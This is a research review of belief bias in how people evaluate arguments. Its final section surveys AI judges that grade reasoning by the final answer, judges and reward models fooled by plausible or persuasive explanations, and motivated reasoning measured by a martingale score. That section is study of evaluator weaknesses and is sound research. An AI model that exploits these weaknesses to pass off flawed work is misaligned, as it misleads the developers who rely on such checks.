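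The best-known experiment with everyday evidence dates from 1979, when Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one suggesting that it does and one that it doesn't. The researchers swapped the methods of the two studies for half the students, so neither result always came with the better method. Students found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, and after reading both they said they held their original view more strongly.

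Readers who count their prior beliefs twice would come to disagree more in this way after seeing the same mixed evidence. But the students reported their own changes of view, and people can feel surer of an opinion without having changed it. The ratings of the studies' methods are also hard to interpret, because some distrust of a surprising result can be reasonable.

### The Argument Evaluation Test

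Lord and colleagues could compare groups of students, but two studies per student are too few to measure how much one person relies on belief. That requires many judgments from the same person on arguments whose quality the researchers already know. Keith Stanovich and Richard West designed the Argument Evaluation Test for this purpose in 1997. People first said how much they agreed with claims on 23 topics. For each topic, they then read a short argument, a counterargument and a reply to the counterargument, and rated the quality of the reply.

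Stanovich and West relied on their own intuition to write stronger and weaker replies, and then had eight experts in philosophy rate them. The experts' ratings served as the measure of quality. For each person, Stanovich and West then found the weights a and b that best fitted this equation across the arguments:

person's rating = constant + a × experts' rating + b × person's belief

The weight a measures how closely someone's ratings follow the experts', and b measures how closely they follow the person's own beliefs. Both have to be in the same equation because belief and argument quality can be correlated by chance. Suppose a person's ratings correlate 0.5 with their beliefs and 0.4 with the experts' ratings, and their beliefs correlate 0.3 with the experts' ratings. Some of the 0.5 then reflects good judgement, because the person tends to believe the claims that have better arguments.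 If all three sets of scores are in standard deviations, b is (0.5 − 0.4 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²), or about 0.42, and a is about 0.27.

Belief and expert opinion each helped predict people's ratings. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) describes belief as the stronger predictor. Stanovich and West also found that people whose ratings followed the experts' more closely were less influenced by their own beliefs.

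Part of this relationship may come from the arithmetic. When belief and quality are uncorrelated, the squares of the two weights can't add up to more than 1, so someone with an a of 0.9 can't have a b above about 0.44. Individual scores are also imprecise because they are based on only 23 arguments. The b of 0.42 in the example has a standard error of about 0.19, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.8.

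Another possible weakness is that the experts have belief bias of their own. Averaging eight ratings removes it only if the experts disagree with one another about the claims. If most of them shared an opinion, a participant who held the opposite opinion would look like a poor judge of arguments partly for disagreeing with the philosophers about the claims.

### Relevant and irrelevant reasons

Wolfe and Kurby avoided the need for expert ratings by making the bad reasons plainly irrelevant. They wrote 40 one-sentence arguments about television violence and spanking, half supporting a claim and half opposing it. Half of each kind gave a relevant reason, and the rest gave an irrelevant one, such as that television violence does not cause real violence "because violent television programs contain mostly males." Students had stated their beliefs in an online survey early in the semester. In the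 experiment, they judged whether each argument was acceptable, meaning that the reason supported the claim, or flawed, meaning that it didn't.

Wolfe and Kurby used these yes-or-no verdicts to calculate discriminability (d′) and the criterion separately. In the first experiment, 40 students with firm beliefs on both topics applied a more lenient criterion to arguments whose claims they believed. They weren't especially good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, and belief made no significant difference to how well they did it. For television violence, d′ was 0.82 for arguments against the claim and 0.45 for arguments in favour. At a neutral criterion, a d′ of 0.82 means accepting about 66% of sound arguments and 34% of unsound ones.

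The second experiment had 118 students and included people with no firm opinion. If strong beliefs get in the way of reasoning, these neutral students should have done better than the others, but they did not. Students' criteria again varied with their beliefs. The more they believed that spanking works, the lower their criterion for arguments that it does (a correlation of −0.42) and the higher their criterion for arguments that it doesn't (0.24). For television violence, the correlations were −0.30 and 0.14, and the second was not statistically significant.

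In the third experiment, 173 students also answered 18 verbal reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Students with higher scores were better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, but shifted their criterion just as much. In all three experiments, Wolfe and Kurby checked whether students who were good at spotting unsound arguments showed less bias. Two of the twelve comparisons were significant, both for arguments in favour of spanking.

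The evidence that the criterion shifts is strong, since the shift appeared for both topics in every experiment. The evidence that discriminability stays the same is weaker, because each student judged only five sound and five unsound arguments on each side of each topic, so changing one answer moved that student's acceptance rate by 20 percentage points. Averaging over students reduces this noise, but the experiments could still have missed a modest effect of belief on d′.

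The Bayesian defence of belief-dependent ratings doesn't easily apply to these students, because they were judging only whether a reason was relevant. The sex of television characters is no evidence about whether programmes cause violence, whatever the reader thinks of television.

Wolfe and Kurby suggest that people scrutinise an argument more when they disbelieve its claim. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had found in two experiments that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and try harder to refute them. Someone looking for objections can find them to good arguments as well as bad ones, and the extra scrutiny then lowers the ratings of both. This would explain why Wolfe and Kurby's students were harder on arguments they disagreed with but no more accurate in judging them.

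### Political arguments in a paragraph

One-sentence arguments are easy to control but don't much resemble what people read. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, by Deans-Browne and Singmann in *Cognition*, reports three experiments that used short paragraphs like those people post on social media. The arguments covered ten divisive political claims, and each participant saw arguments about eight of them. Participants rated how true each claim was on a seven-point scale, from "extremely false" to "extremely true", and rated one argument about each claim on a six-point scale, from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". Half the arguments each participant saw supported the claim and half opposed it.

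The good arguments in the first two experiments gave statistical or causal evidence. One compared the rate of gun murders in the United States with the average for 22 other rich countries. The bad arguments were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Deans-Browne and Singmann first showed the arguments side by side to 49 Americans, mostly Democrats, to check that people could tell the good arguments from the bad ones.

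In Experiment 1, participants rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but their ratings depended more on whether they agreed with the argument. Deans-Browne and colleagues put the effect of belief at about two and a half times the effect of quality. Hedrih (2025), in a news report on the research, *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, puts it at roughly three times.

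Asking people for their opinions first might have suggested that their opinions ought to count, so in Experiment 2 half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. The order made no apparent difference, and the other results were the same, although these participants had less education on average.

The bad arguments so far had a mixture of faults, so it was unclear which fault people minded. Experiment 3 compared two faults, in a sample with nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Authority-based arguments relied on endorsement by a well-known person or organisation. The one for legal abortion mainly reported that Joe Biden, then president, supported it. Inconsistent arguments began and ended with evidence for the conclusion but had evidence against it in the middle. One began with the safety of abortion, moved to the objection that it makes human lives disposable,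 and ended with women's rights over their bodies. Participants liked the good arguments best and the authority-based ones least.

Deans-Browne told Hedrih that the inconsistent arguments "did not make much sense if you read them carefully", and found it surprising that people preferred them. The preference looks quite reasonable in terms of the likelihood ratio, because two good pieces of evidence for a claim and one against it can still leave some support. A Democratic president's endorsement of legal abortion is hardly evidence at all, because the president would probably endorse it whether or not the arguments for it were sound. An appeal to a trustworthy expert would be a better argument.

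Experiment 3 also checked the effect of belief. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning inconsistent arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning participants preferred the left-leaning version, and right-leaning participants preferred the right-leaning one. Differences in evidence between the two texts can't explain these preferences, but readers' prior knowledge might partly explain them. Someone who thinks the facts favouring abortion rights are important and the objections minor will find that the same sentences support a conclusion for abortion rights better than one against.

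### The size of the two effects

Deans-Browne and colleagues ran a similar study with 152 Americans. Each person rated four good arguments, two inconsistent ones and two based on authority, all 75 words long. On the six-point scale, good arguments scored 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones and 1.45 points higher than those based on authority.

Each extra point of belief in a claim raised the rating of an argument for it by 0.30 points and lowered the rating of an argument against it by 0.35. The average effect is 0.325 points per step, or 1.95 points over the six steps from one end of the belief scale to the other, which is about a third more than the largest effect of quality. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this study as a successful replication, though the same research group ran both this study and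 the original.

Belief raised or lowered the ratings of all three kinds of argument by about the same amount, so there was no sign of the interaction found with syllogisms. However, whether an interaction appears can depend on the analysis. In an earlier conference abstract, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023), Deans-Browne and Singmann found no interaction when they treated the ratings as a continuous scale. When they reduced the ratings to good or bad and applied signal detection theory, people with stronger beliefs discriminated better.

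The two analyses can disagree because d′ measures the gap between good and bad arguments in standard deviations. Suppose good arguments score 0.7 points higher than bad ones in each of two groups. If the standard deviation of ratings is 1.4 in the first group and 1.0 in the second, the gap is 0.5 standard deviations in the first and 0.7 in the second. Nobody has settled which scale is right for everyday arguments, so it is too early to say that belief has no effect on how well people distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

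A later study from the same laboratory, *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), found smaller effects. In it, 112 Americans each rated four good and four inconsistent arguments. Each point of belief added 0.20 to the quality rating, or 1.2 points from one end of the belief scale to the other. (The paper prints 0.29 in this multiplication, but its estimate is 0.20.) Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones. Again, there was no sign that belief affected the ratings of one kind of argument more than the other.

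Participants in this study also had clearer instructions than "rate the argument", since they were told to judge how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Someone who took that literally would estimate something like the likelihood ratio and ignore their prior, but the ratings still followed belief.

The participants in these studies were American, but the general pattern also appears in Britain. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) reported two experiments on immigration with a total of 840 British adults. People favourable to immigrants rated pro-immigrant arguments as stronger, and people opposed to immigrants did the reverse, although both groups read the same arguments.

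### Is it fair to compare them?

The title of the *Cognition* paper says that beliefs play a larger role than argument quality. But the size of the quality effect depends on how bad the researchers make the bad arguments. If they had defended legal abortion with an irrelevant fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, the gap between good and bad arguments would surely have been much wider, and quality might have had by far the larger effect. The published figures already vary a good deal with the choice of bad argument.

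| Study | Good arguments compared with | Largest effect of belief | Effect of quality | Belief ÷ quality | Belief points needed to match quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deans-Browne and colleagues | Authority-based | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Deans-Browne and colleagues | Inconsistent | 1.95 | 0.79 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues | Inconsistent | 1.2 | 0.68 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

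The comparison also favours belief because it contrasts people who think a claim extremely false with people who think it extremely true, while the good and bad arguments are far from the extremes of quality. The last column shows how far apart two people's beliefs must be before the difference matters as much as the quality of the argument. Two people who rate a claim one point either side of the middle are two points apart, which is not enough in any row.

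A fairer test would compare how much of the variation in the ratings each factor accounts for. In the 2025 study, half the arguments were good and half inconsistent, so quality moved ratings by 0.34 points either side of the average. Each point of belief moved them by 0.20, so belief accounts for more variation only if people's belief ratings have a standard deviation above 1.7. For the 2024 study, which had three kinds of argument, the threshold is about 1.9. If belief ratings were spread evenly over the seven-point scale, their standard deviation would be 2. On claims as divisive as these, belief probably matters about as much as quality, or slightly more. The abstract's wording, that belief plays "at least as large a role", is easier to defend than the title.

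The effect of belief is still not small, but "three times as large" applies only to these arguments and these participants. The ratio would be different with other arguments, or with people who mostly agreed with one another.

It is also unclear how much of the correlation between belief and ratings is bias. The good arguments came mostly from a website that summarises public debates, so participants may have met them before. Someone may believe in gun control because a statistic about gun murders once convinced them, in which case their high rating of that argument need not be bias. Prior exposure can't easily explain why agreement raised the ratings of appeals to authority by about as much, since few people can have formed their view of abortion by learning Biden's.

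Values complicate the comparison further, because a claim that abortion should be legal is not simply true or false like a claim that a laptop's memory is faulty. An argument from women's rights over their bodies will be stronger for a reader who puts those rights first than for one who puts the life of the foetus first, even if both are consistent. Belief in the claim is therefore partly a proxy for these values. Experimenters could separate the effects of belief and values by changing people's beliefs directly and then asking for ratings, which Deans-Browne told Hedrih was the group's next step.

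### Filling in the argument from memory

One explanation for the effect is that people add their own evidence to an argument they agree with. A supporter of gun control who reads a sentence about gun murders may recall other facts that support the same conclusion, and may then credit the argument with evidence it didn't contain.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues tested this by giving participants a surprise memory task after the ratings. Participants saw ten statements for each argument and rated, on a six-point scale, how confident they were that each had been in it. If people fill in agreeable arguments from memory, they should be more confident that they had read agreeable statements, correctly recognising more of those that were in the argument but also falsely recognising more of those that weren't.

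People could tell old statements from new ones, giving the old ones about 1.45 points more confidence. Whether they agreed with a statement made no significant difference to their confidence overall. Confidence rose slightly with agreement for inconsistent arguments, by 0.24 points from one end of the belief scale to the other, but did not rise for good arguments. Belief had raised the quality ratings of both kinds about equally, so this sort of memory error can't be the main reason it raised them.

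People found it harder to remember which statements had been in the inconsistent arguments, because evidence on both sides could plausibly have appeared. This difficulty may explain the small effect on those arguments. The researchers suspect that people who can't answer a hard question sometimes answer an easier one instead, such as whether the statement seems true. The memory test is indirect, however. A reader might think of supporting facts while rating an argument, rate it higher because of them, and still remember which facts were in the text.

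### One trait or several

If belief bias were a single trait, people who accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions would also overrate political arguments they agreed with. In 2012 Valerie Thompson and Jonathan Evans tested the same people on syllogisms and two everyday tasks. These were a redesigned Argument Evaluation Test and problems about the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are more reliable than small ones. A typical mistake on the latter is to let one vivid case outweigh a survey of hundreds.

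Belief affected judgements on all three tasks, but people who showed strong belief bias on one did not tend to show it on the others. Thompson and Evans had also redesigned the everyday tasks to look for an interaction between belief and argument strength, like the one found with syllogisms. They found it only on the Argument Evaluation Test, and only under conditions that aren't needed to produce it with syllogisms. They concluded that there was little support for treating belief bias in formal and everyday reasoning as one phenomenon.

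A missing correlation is not quite proof that the biases are separate. Random error in each person's scores hides a real relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the share of the variation between people's scores that isn't random error. If both tests had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. With a reliability of 0.2, it would appear as 0.12 and be easy to miss. Belief bias scores may well be this unreliable. In 1983, a student's verdict on one valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion barely predicted the same student's verdict on another, even though the two tasks were nearly the same.

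The evidence on ability is another reason to doubt that bias is a single trait that good reasoners have less of. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) report that myside bias has very little relation to intelligence across many kinds of test, and Wolfe and Kurby's results with the law school questions agree. The better reasoners in the syllogism experiments did differ from the others, but in how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones when they doubted the conclusion. People can become better at judging arguments and still readily accept those whose conclusions they agree with.

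Even within one task, the bias depends on how people answer. Thompson and Evans asked participants to explain their ratings in writing. A conclusion's believability had a strong effect on the ratings but a fairly weak one on the written explanations. *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* reports two studies that taught people the law of large numbers and then gave them everyday problems with agreeable, neutral and disagreeable conclusions. Belief bias disappeared from the written justifications but remained in the ratings.

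People may find it easier to rate an argument from a general impression than to write down a bad reason and see it on the page. The written answers might also hide some bias, since researchers have to sort them into categories. A reader can also give a good objection to an argument they dislike but not object to the same fault in one they like. Still, the contrast after training suggests that people can know what is wrong with an argument and give it a high score anyway.

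A short syllogism test would therefore be a poor way to screen out belief bias when choosing people to judge arguments. It would be more useful to record what each person believes about the claims they will judge, and to ask for a written reason with the score.

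## AI judges that grade the reasoning by the answer, 2022 to 2026

Language models could easily pick up belief bias from the human-written text they learn from. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported that large language models, like people, judge syllogisms partly by how believable the conclusion is. A 2024 paper by Andrew Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues covered syllogisms and the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. This bias matters more now that developers use models to judge other models' reasoning, because a judge that goes by the conclusion will approve bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

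### Syllogisms again

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten open models on syllogisms covering all 64 possible pairs of premises. The models had to answer either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that two of the models accepted on 384 syllogisms.

| | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning first | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, reasoning first |
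|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100 | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 61 | 93 | 61 | 93 |
| Invalid, believable | 33 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Effect of belief | 35 | 10 | 21 | 1 |

The last row shows how much more often believable conclusions were accepted than unbelievable ones, the same measure used for the students of 1983. When Qwen2.5 answered at once, the difference was 35 points, close to the students' lowest figure of 38. But the model was far better at logic, with validity raising its acceptance rate by 63 points, compared with at most 35 for the students. It also didn't show the students' belief-by-validity interaction, since validity made slightly more difference when the conclusion was believable.

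As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged a model's activations when it was about to answer "valid", did the same for "invalid", and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, by asking the model whether single statements were true.

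The validity and plausibility directions had a similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions for two unrelated distinctions had similarities to the validity direction of −0.17 to 0.13. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations could reverse its judgment of whether a syllogism was valid, and adding the validity direction could reverse its judgment of whether a statement was true. Models whose two directions were more similar tended to show more belief bias.

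This is good evidence that the models partly confuse validity with truth. It doesn't settle whether belief lowers the standard for accepting an argument or makes the argument seem better, because the researchers took their measurements just before the verdict, when the two would be hard to tell apart. The similarity between the two directions also can't fully explain belief bias, because reasoning first greatly reduced the bias without making the directions noticeably less alike. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the confusion comes from training text, in which most valid arguments also have true premises.

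### A competition that penalises belief bias

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, made the problem into a contest in 2026. Task 11 gave entrants 960 syllogisms, divided almost equally between the four combinations of validity and believability. It scored them by this formula:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A system with 95% accuracy scores 95 if its content effect is zero, 56 if it is one percentage point, and 34 if it is five.

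*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) describes one entry, which took a vote among five combinations of model and prompt. When the vote split three to two, a logic program called Z3 decided. The plausibility of a conclusion can't affect Z3's verdict, but a language model must first translate each syllogism into symbols. In the team's own cross-validation, the vote alone was right 93.4% of the time, and adding Z3 raised this to 94.3%. Z3 overruled the majority 30 times and was right 19 times. All 11 mistakes were on valid arguments that the language model had mistranslated.

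Akinfaderin and Diallo say that the tie-breaker reduced the content effect from 3.39 to 2.85, and they interpret split votes as a sign of belief bias. Their percentages give little support for this. Across all 960 syllogisms, believability changed acceptance by less than one point on average, with or without the tie-breaker. They calculated the content effect on batches of 192 syllogisms. In batches of that size, an unbiased system of similar accuracy would show an effect of about three points by chance alone.

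The competition's measure also seems to count errors that have nothing to do with belief. Used alone, Z3 got about 98% of invalid syllogisms right but only 52% of valid ones. Believability changed these figures by no more than about three points, yet Z3's content effect was still 26. The measure therefore gives much the same penalty to a system that labels too many syllogisms invalid as to one that judges them by whether their conclusions are believable.

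Having a model reason before it judged did not always reduce belief bias. In one trial, Llama 4 Maverick's content effect, a measure of this bias, rose from 3.83 when its prompt contained worked examples to 10.11 when the examples also spelled out the reasoning. Several open models voting together show very little belief bias on short syllogisms, but judging a solution that runs to thousands of words is much harder.

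### An audit with 720 correct solutions

Developers often measure a model's mathematical ability with Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts gives the right final answer. A lucky guess therefore counts as much as good reasoning. Xumeng Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@k to correct this. It counts an attempt only if the answer is right and an AI judge approves the reasoning.

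Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether the judges detect bad reasoning. They collected 720 correct solutions by two small Qwen3.5 models to problems from a 2026 American competition (in English, Turkish and Portuguese), a Turkish olympiad and Portuguese school exams. A simple program made four damaged copies of each solution.

In the first copy, the program changed a single number in the middle of the reasoning. In the second, it deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and put the correct answer back at the end. In the third, it changed only the final answer. In the fourth, it replaced the correct answer with the same wrong number everywhere it appeared, so that the reasoning and the final answer agreed. The wrong numbers were near misses, such as the right number plus one or the right number with two digits swapped.

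Three AI judges then graded all 3,600 versions three times each, and each judge's majority verdict counted. DeepSeek's V4-Flash is by far the largest judge, and R1-distill, the smallest, is the one Wen and colleagues had used. The instructions put "strong emphasis" on the reasoning and told the judge to report errors even if the final answer was correct. The table shows the percentage of solutions each judge approved.

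| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed in the middle | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Wrong answer carried through the reasoning | 25 | 54 | 62 |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution had no measurable effect on any judge. V4-Flash could tell solutions with a changed final answer from unchanged ones (signal detection d′ of about 2.4), but it couldn't do the same for solutions with a changed number in the middle (d′ of about 0).

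The copies in the last row carry the wrong answer through the reasoning. This damages more of the solution than changing only the final answer, so a judge that checked the steps should approve fewer of them. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 approved more, so they seem to have relied heavily on whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. R1-distill approved fewer, but it had already approved 71% of the solutions in which only the answer was wrong, so it was a poor check on either kind of error.

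Some of the missed errors may not deserve a rejection. Most of these solutions ran to many thousands of words, and the reasoning usually continues as if the number had not been changed. A human marker might well treat the changed number as a minor writing mistake. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand how much each changed number mattered to the later steps. Deleting a quarter of the reasoning is a more serious flaw, but it led to a drop of only 3 to 8 points. However, the last part of a long solution may only recheck an answer the model has already reached.

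The reasoning did have some effect on the judges' verdicts. Qwen3.6 approved 95% of the correct answers from current models but only 62% of those from the older Qwen2.5 family, because something in the older models' reasoning led it to reject them. The audit shows that these judges miss particular errors, including some obvious ones, and that the final answer influences them far more than a wrong number in the reasoning does.

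When solvers had 64 attempts, the judge lowered the older models' scores by 19.7 points on average but current models' scores by only 4.1. A problem still counts as solved if the judge approves any one of the correct attempts. If the judge has an independent 95% chance of approving each correct attempt, it will reject both attempts on a problem with only two correct ones just once in 400 times. For current models, CoT-Pass@k is therefore almost the same as Pass@k, and a high score is little evidence of good reasoning.

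### Right answers with flawed reasoning

The audit could not show how people would have graded the same solutions. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, compared people and models on a similar task. They made 1,001 solutions that reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. Some lacked an essential step, some had their steps in random order, and some only asserted the answer in academic language. Others relied on a fact that the researchers had removed from the problem.

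Nine AI models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant flawless. Each could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself. They gave sound solutions full marks at least 90% of the time, and almost never gave full marks to a flawed solution with a wrong answer. But when the reasoning was flawed and the answer was right, GPT-5 gave full marks 48% of the time and Claude Fable 5, the most accurate grader, 17%. OpenAI's older o1 did so 75% of the time.

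The researchers also tested 195 Americans, who solved and graded easier, school-level problems. They solved 81% correctly. They gave full marks to 20% of flawed solutions with wrong answers and 26% of those with right answers, so a right answer made only a small difference. GPT-5's corresponding rates were under 3% for wrong answers and 48% for right ones.

These results don't show that people are generally better graders. The models also graded harder problems, on which they did worse. The flaws also differed between the two sets. The solutions with wrong answers contained ordinary mistakes, such as bad arithmetic, while many of those with right answers were missing a step. People struggled with missing steps too, and did little better than chance on them.

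Some of the supposed errors are also debatable. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution goes from 40 miles remaining after the first stop to 25 miles between stops without writing down 40 − 15. Many teachers would give that full marks. The instructions did list logical leaps as a serious fault, but none of the low marks in the sample gradings were attributed to a missing step.

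Another solution uses invented principles to conclude that a collection of 60 vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks contains 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, which Sun and colleagues treat as a case of the judge excusing empty reasoning. But the solution also includes a good check of the answer, that 20 plus twice 20 is 60, though this doesn't show how to find the answer.

Another experiment avoids some of these problems by keeping the reasoning fixed. The researchers took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added one to the final answer. The models changed their verdict in 50% to 87% of cases. Replacing only the activations that represented the answer had a similar effect. The models had therefore accepted much of this reasoning because of the answer at the end. As in the audit, however, the new answer no longer matched the reasoning, so a model could have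 rejected the solution without knowing the correct answer.

Process reward models, which developers train to score each step of a solution separately, have the same problem. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 94% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 68% of those with right answers.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the training labels are partly to blame. To avoid paying people to mark every step, developers often have a model continue from a step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can recover from a bad step, so the bad step may get a good label. If this is right, a judge can learn to grade steps by the answer even though it never sees the answer when it scores them.

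### When the explanation sells the answer

Judges can also make the reverse mistake and accept a wrong answer because of the explanation that comes with it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can process images. Each judge saw a picture, such as a medical scan or a chart, with a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. In the main set of the benchmark, called JUPE, 96 of the 180 answers were wrong.

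The researchers kept the answers the same and varied the explanations. Plain explanations were ordinary justifications written after the answer, while reasoning chains were written along with it. Persuasive explanations used one of 41 techniques, including threats and appeals to authority. These are the average percentages of answers the judges accepted.

| | No explanation | Plain explanation | Reasoning chain | Persuasive explanation |
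|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 76.7 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 87.4 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 57.6 | 70.3 | 71.4 | 70.1 |
| d′ | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Criterion, c | −0.46 | −0.84 | −0.88 | −0.84 |

When given a plain explanation, the judges rejected wrong answers less often, by 12.7 percentage points, but they also accepted more correct ones. The last two rows are calculated from the average percentages. When Cai and colleagues calculated them separately for each judge, the criterion fell by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, and d′ showed no clear change. Overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the problem.

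The persuasive techniques worked no better than a plain explanation, but it mattered that the explanation supported the answer. Generic, irrelevant text made the judges slightly less willing to accept the answer, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much less willing. The judges were therefore responding to the explanation's content, not just to the extra text.

Two judges were exceptions. With plain explanations, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 67.7% of wrong answers, up from 61.5%, and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 38.5%, up from 28.1%. Explanations had little effect on Gemini, while Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But Luna was misled on a second set of pictures, so its resistance may not carry over to other tasks.

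An explanation can rationally raise confidence in an answer if good explanations are easier to write for correct answers. In JUPE, though, the same model produced a supporting explanation for every answer, right or wrong. If these explanations were about equally convincing in both cases, their likelihood ratio was close to 1 and they should not have raised the judges' confidence. The steady d′ fits this, since the judges accepted more answers without becoming clearly better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

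Most of the judges also couldn't answer these questions reliably themselves. Their average accuracy was 52%, and anyone who doesn't know an answer has more reason to listen to an explanation. Cai and colleagues therefore added 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, and paired them with wrong answers. The judges rejected 84% of these wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 77% when they came with a persuasive one. Persuasive explanations therefore had less effect when the judges could work out the answer, but they still had some.

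### The martingale test

A judge that reasons before giving a verdict could correct a bad first impression or just find reasons to keep it. The martingale test can help distinguish the two. It applies the rule that a reader's expected changes of mind should average out to zero. Someone who thinks a claim is 80% likely may end up at 95% or 40% after seeing the evidence, but they should not be able to predict which way their estimate will move on average, because if they could, they should have changed it already.

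He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measure for AI systems. They recorded a model's belief before and after a step of reasoning, repeated this for many questions, and fitted a straight line:

change in belief = constant + M × prior

The slope, M, is the martingale score, and it should be zero. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise more than beliefs that start low. With an M of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 moves 8 percentage points further upwards, on average, than one that starts at 0.1. The readers who counted their prior twice when judging a test would get an M of about 0.11.

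The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three tasks: forecasting events, responding to contested opinions from an online forum, and deciding whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Each model worked under three sets of instructions. When a model reasoned on its own, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. M averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.10 for opinions and 0.09 for papers. Telling models to think critically made hardly any difference overall.

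When two copies of a model instead debated opposite sides of a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. But debate often produced clearly positive scores on the scientific papers, so it does not fix the problem on every task.

To measure belief, He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each model's text and estimate how strongly it favoured a claim. Random errors in that estimate would push M below zero, because an opening belief that GPT-4o overestimated would then seem to fall. That makes the positive scores more convincing. But a writer may begin cautiously and finish with a firm conclusion without having changed their mind, which would push M above zero.

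A score of zero doesn't prove that a model reasons well either, because a model that never changed its mind would get zero, as would one that raised every belief by the same amount. He and colleagues found some evidence that the score measures something harmful, since models with scores further from zero made worse forecasts. They found no such relationship for the scientific papers, possibly because acceptance decisions are a poor measure of a paper's quality.

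The experiment tested how models revise their own views, not how they grade another system's reasoning, and the models are old by the standards of 2026. But deciding on a paper is close to what AI judges do, so the results are a reason to doubt that a judge's reasoning is an independent check on its first impression.

### Belief or knowledge

The students of 1983 relied on general beliefs about cigarettes and police dogs, whereas a judge that has just worked out that the answer is 20 has information about this particular problem. It may seem unfair to call the judge's use of that information a bias.

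Knowing the answer helps a judge, because a solution that ends in a wrong answer must contain a flaw. A right answer is weaker evidence that the reasoning is sound. Suppose 80% of a system's solutions are sound, and flawed solutions reach the right answer 30% of the time. A right answer then raises the probability that the reasoning is sound from 80% to 93%. If flawed solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time, the probability rises only to 82%.

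A judge that approves solutions with right answers can therefore be correct most of the time. But a developer who has already checked the answers, as anyone who uses CoT-Pass@k has, learns little about the reasoning from the judge's approval. Treating that approval as separate evidence would count the right answer twice. In the experiment on flawed solutions with right answers, the answer gave no information about which solutions were sound, so relying on it was a mistake.

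Knowledge of the answer also doesn't explain all the results. A judge that only compared each solution with its own answer would reject a wrong answer equally often whether or not the reasoning supported it, but V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did not. In JUPE, judges that could answer the easy questions still accepted more wrong answers when someone had argued for those answers. These judges seem to use several clues, including whether the answer matches their own, whether the solution is coherent, and whether the text sounds reasonable.

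Sun and colleagues had another model sort the judges' written reasoning by method, and found that judges often solved the problem first and then looked for the same answer in the solution. In other cases they went through the solution step by step and still missed or excused the flaw. The sorting matched human labels only about three times in four, and the written reasoning may not reflect how a judge reached its verdict.

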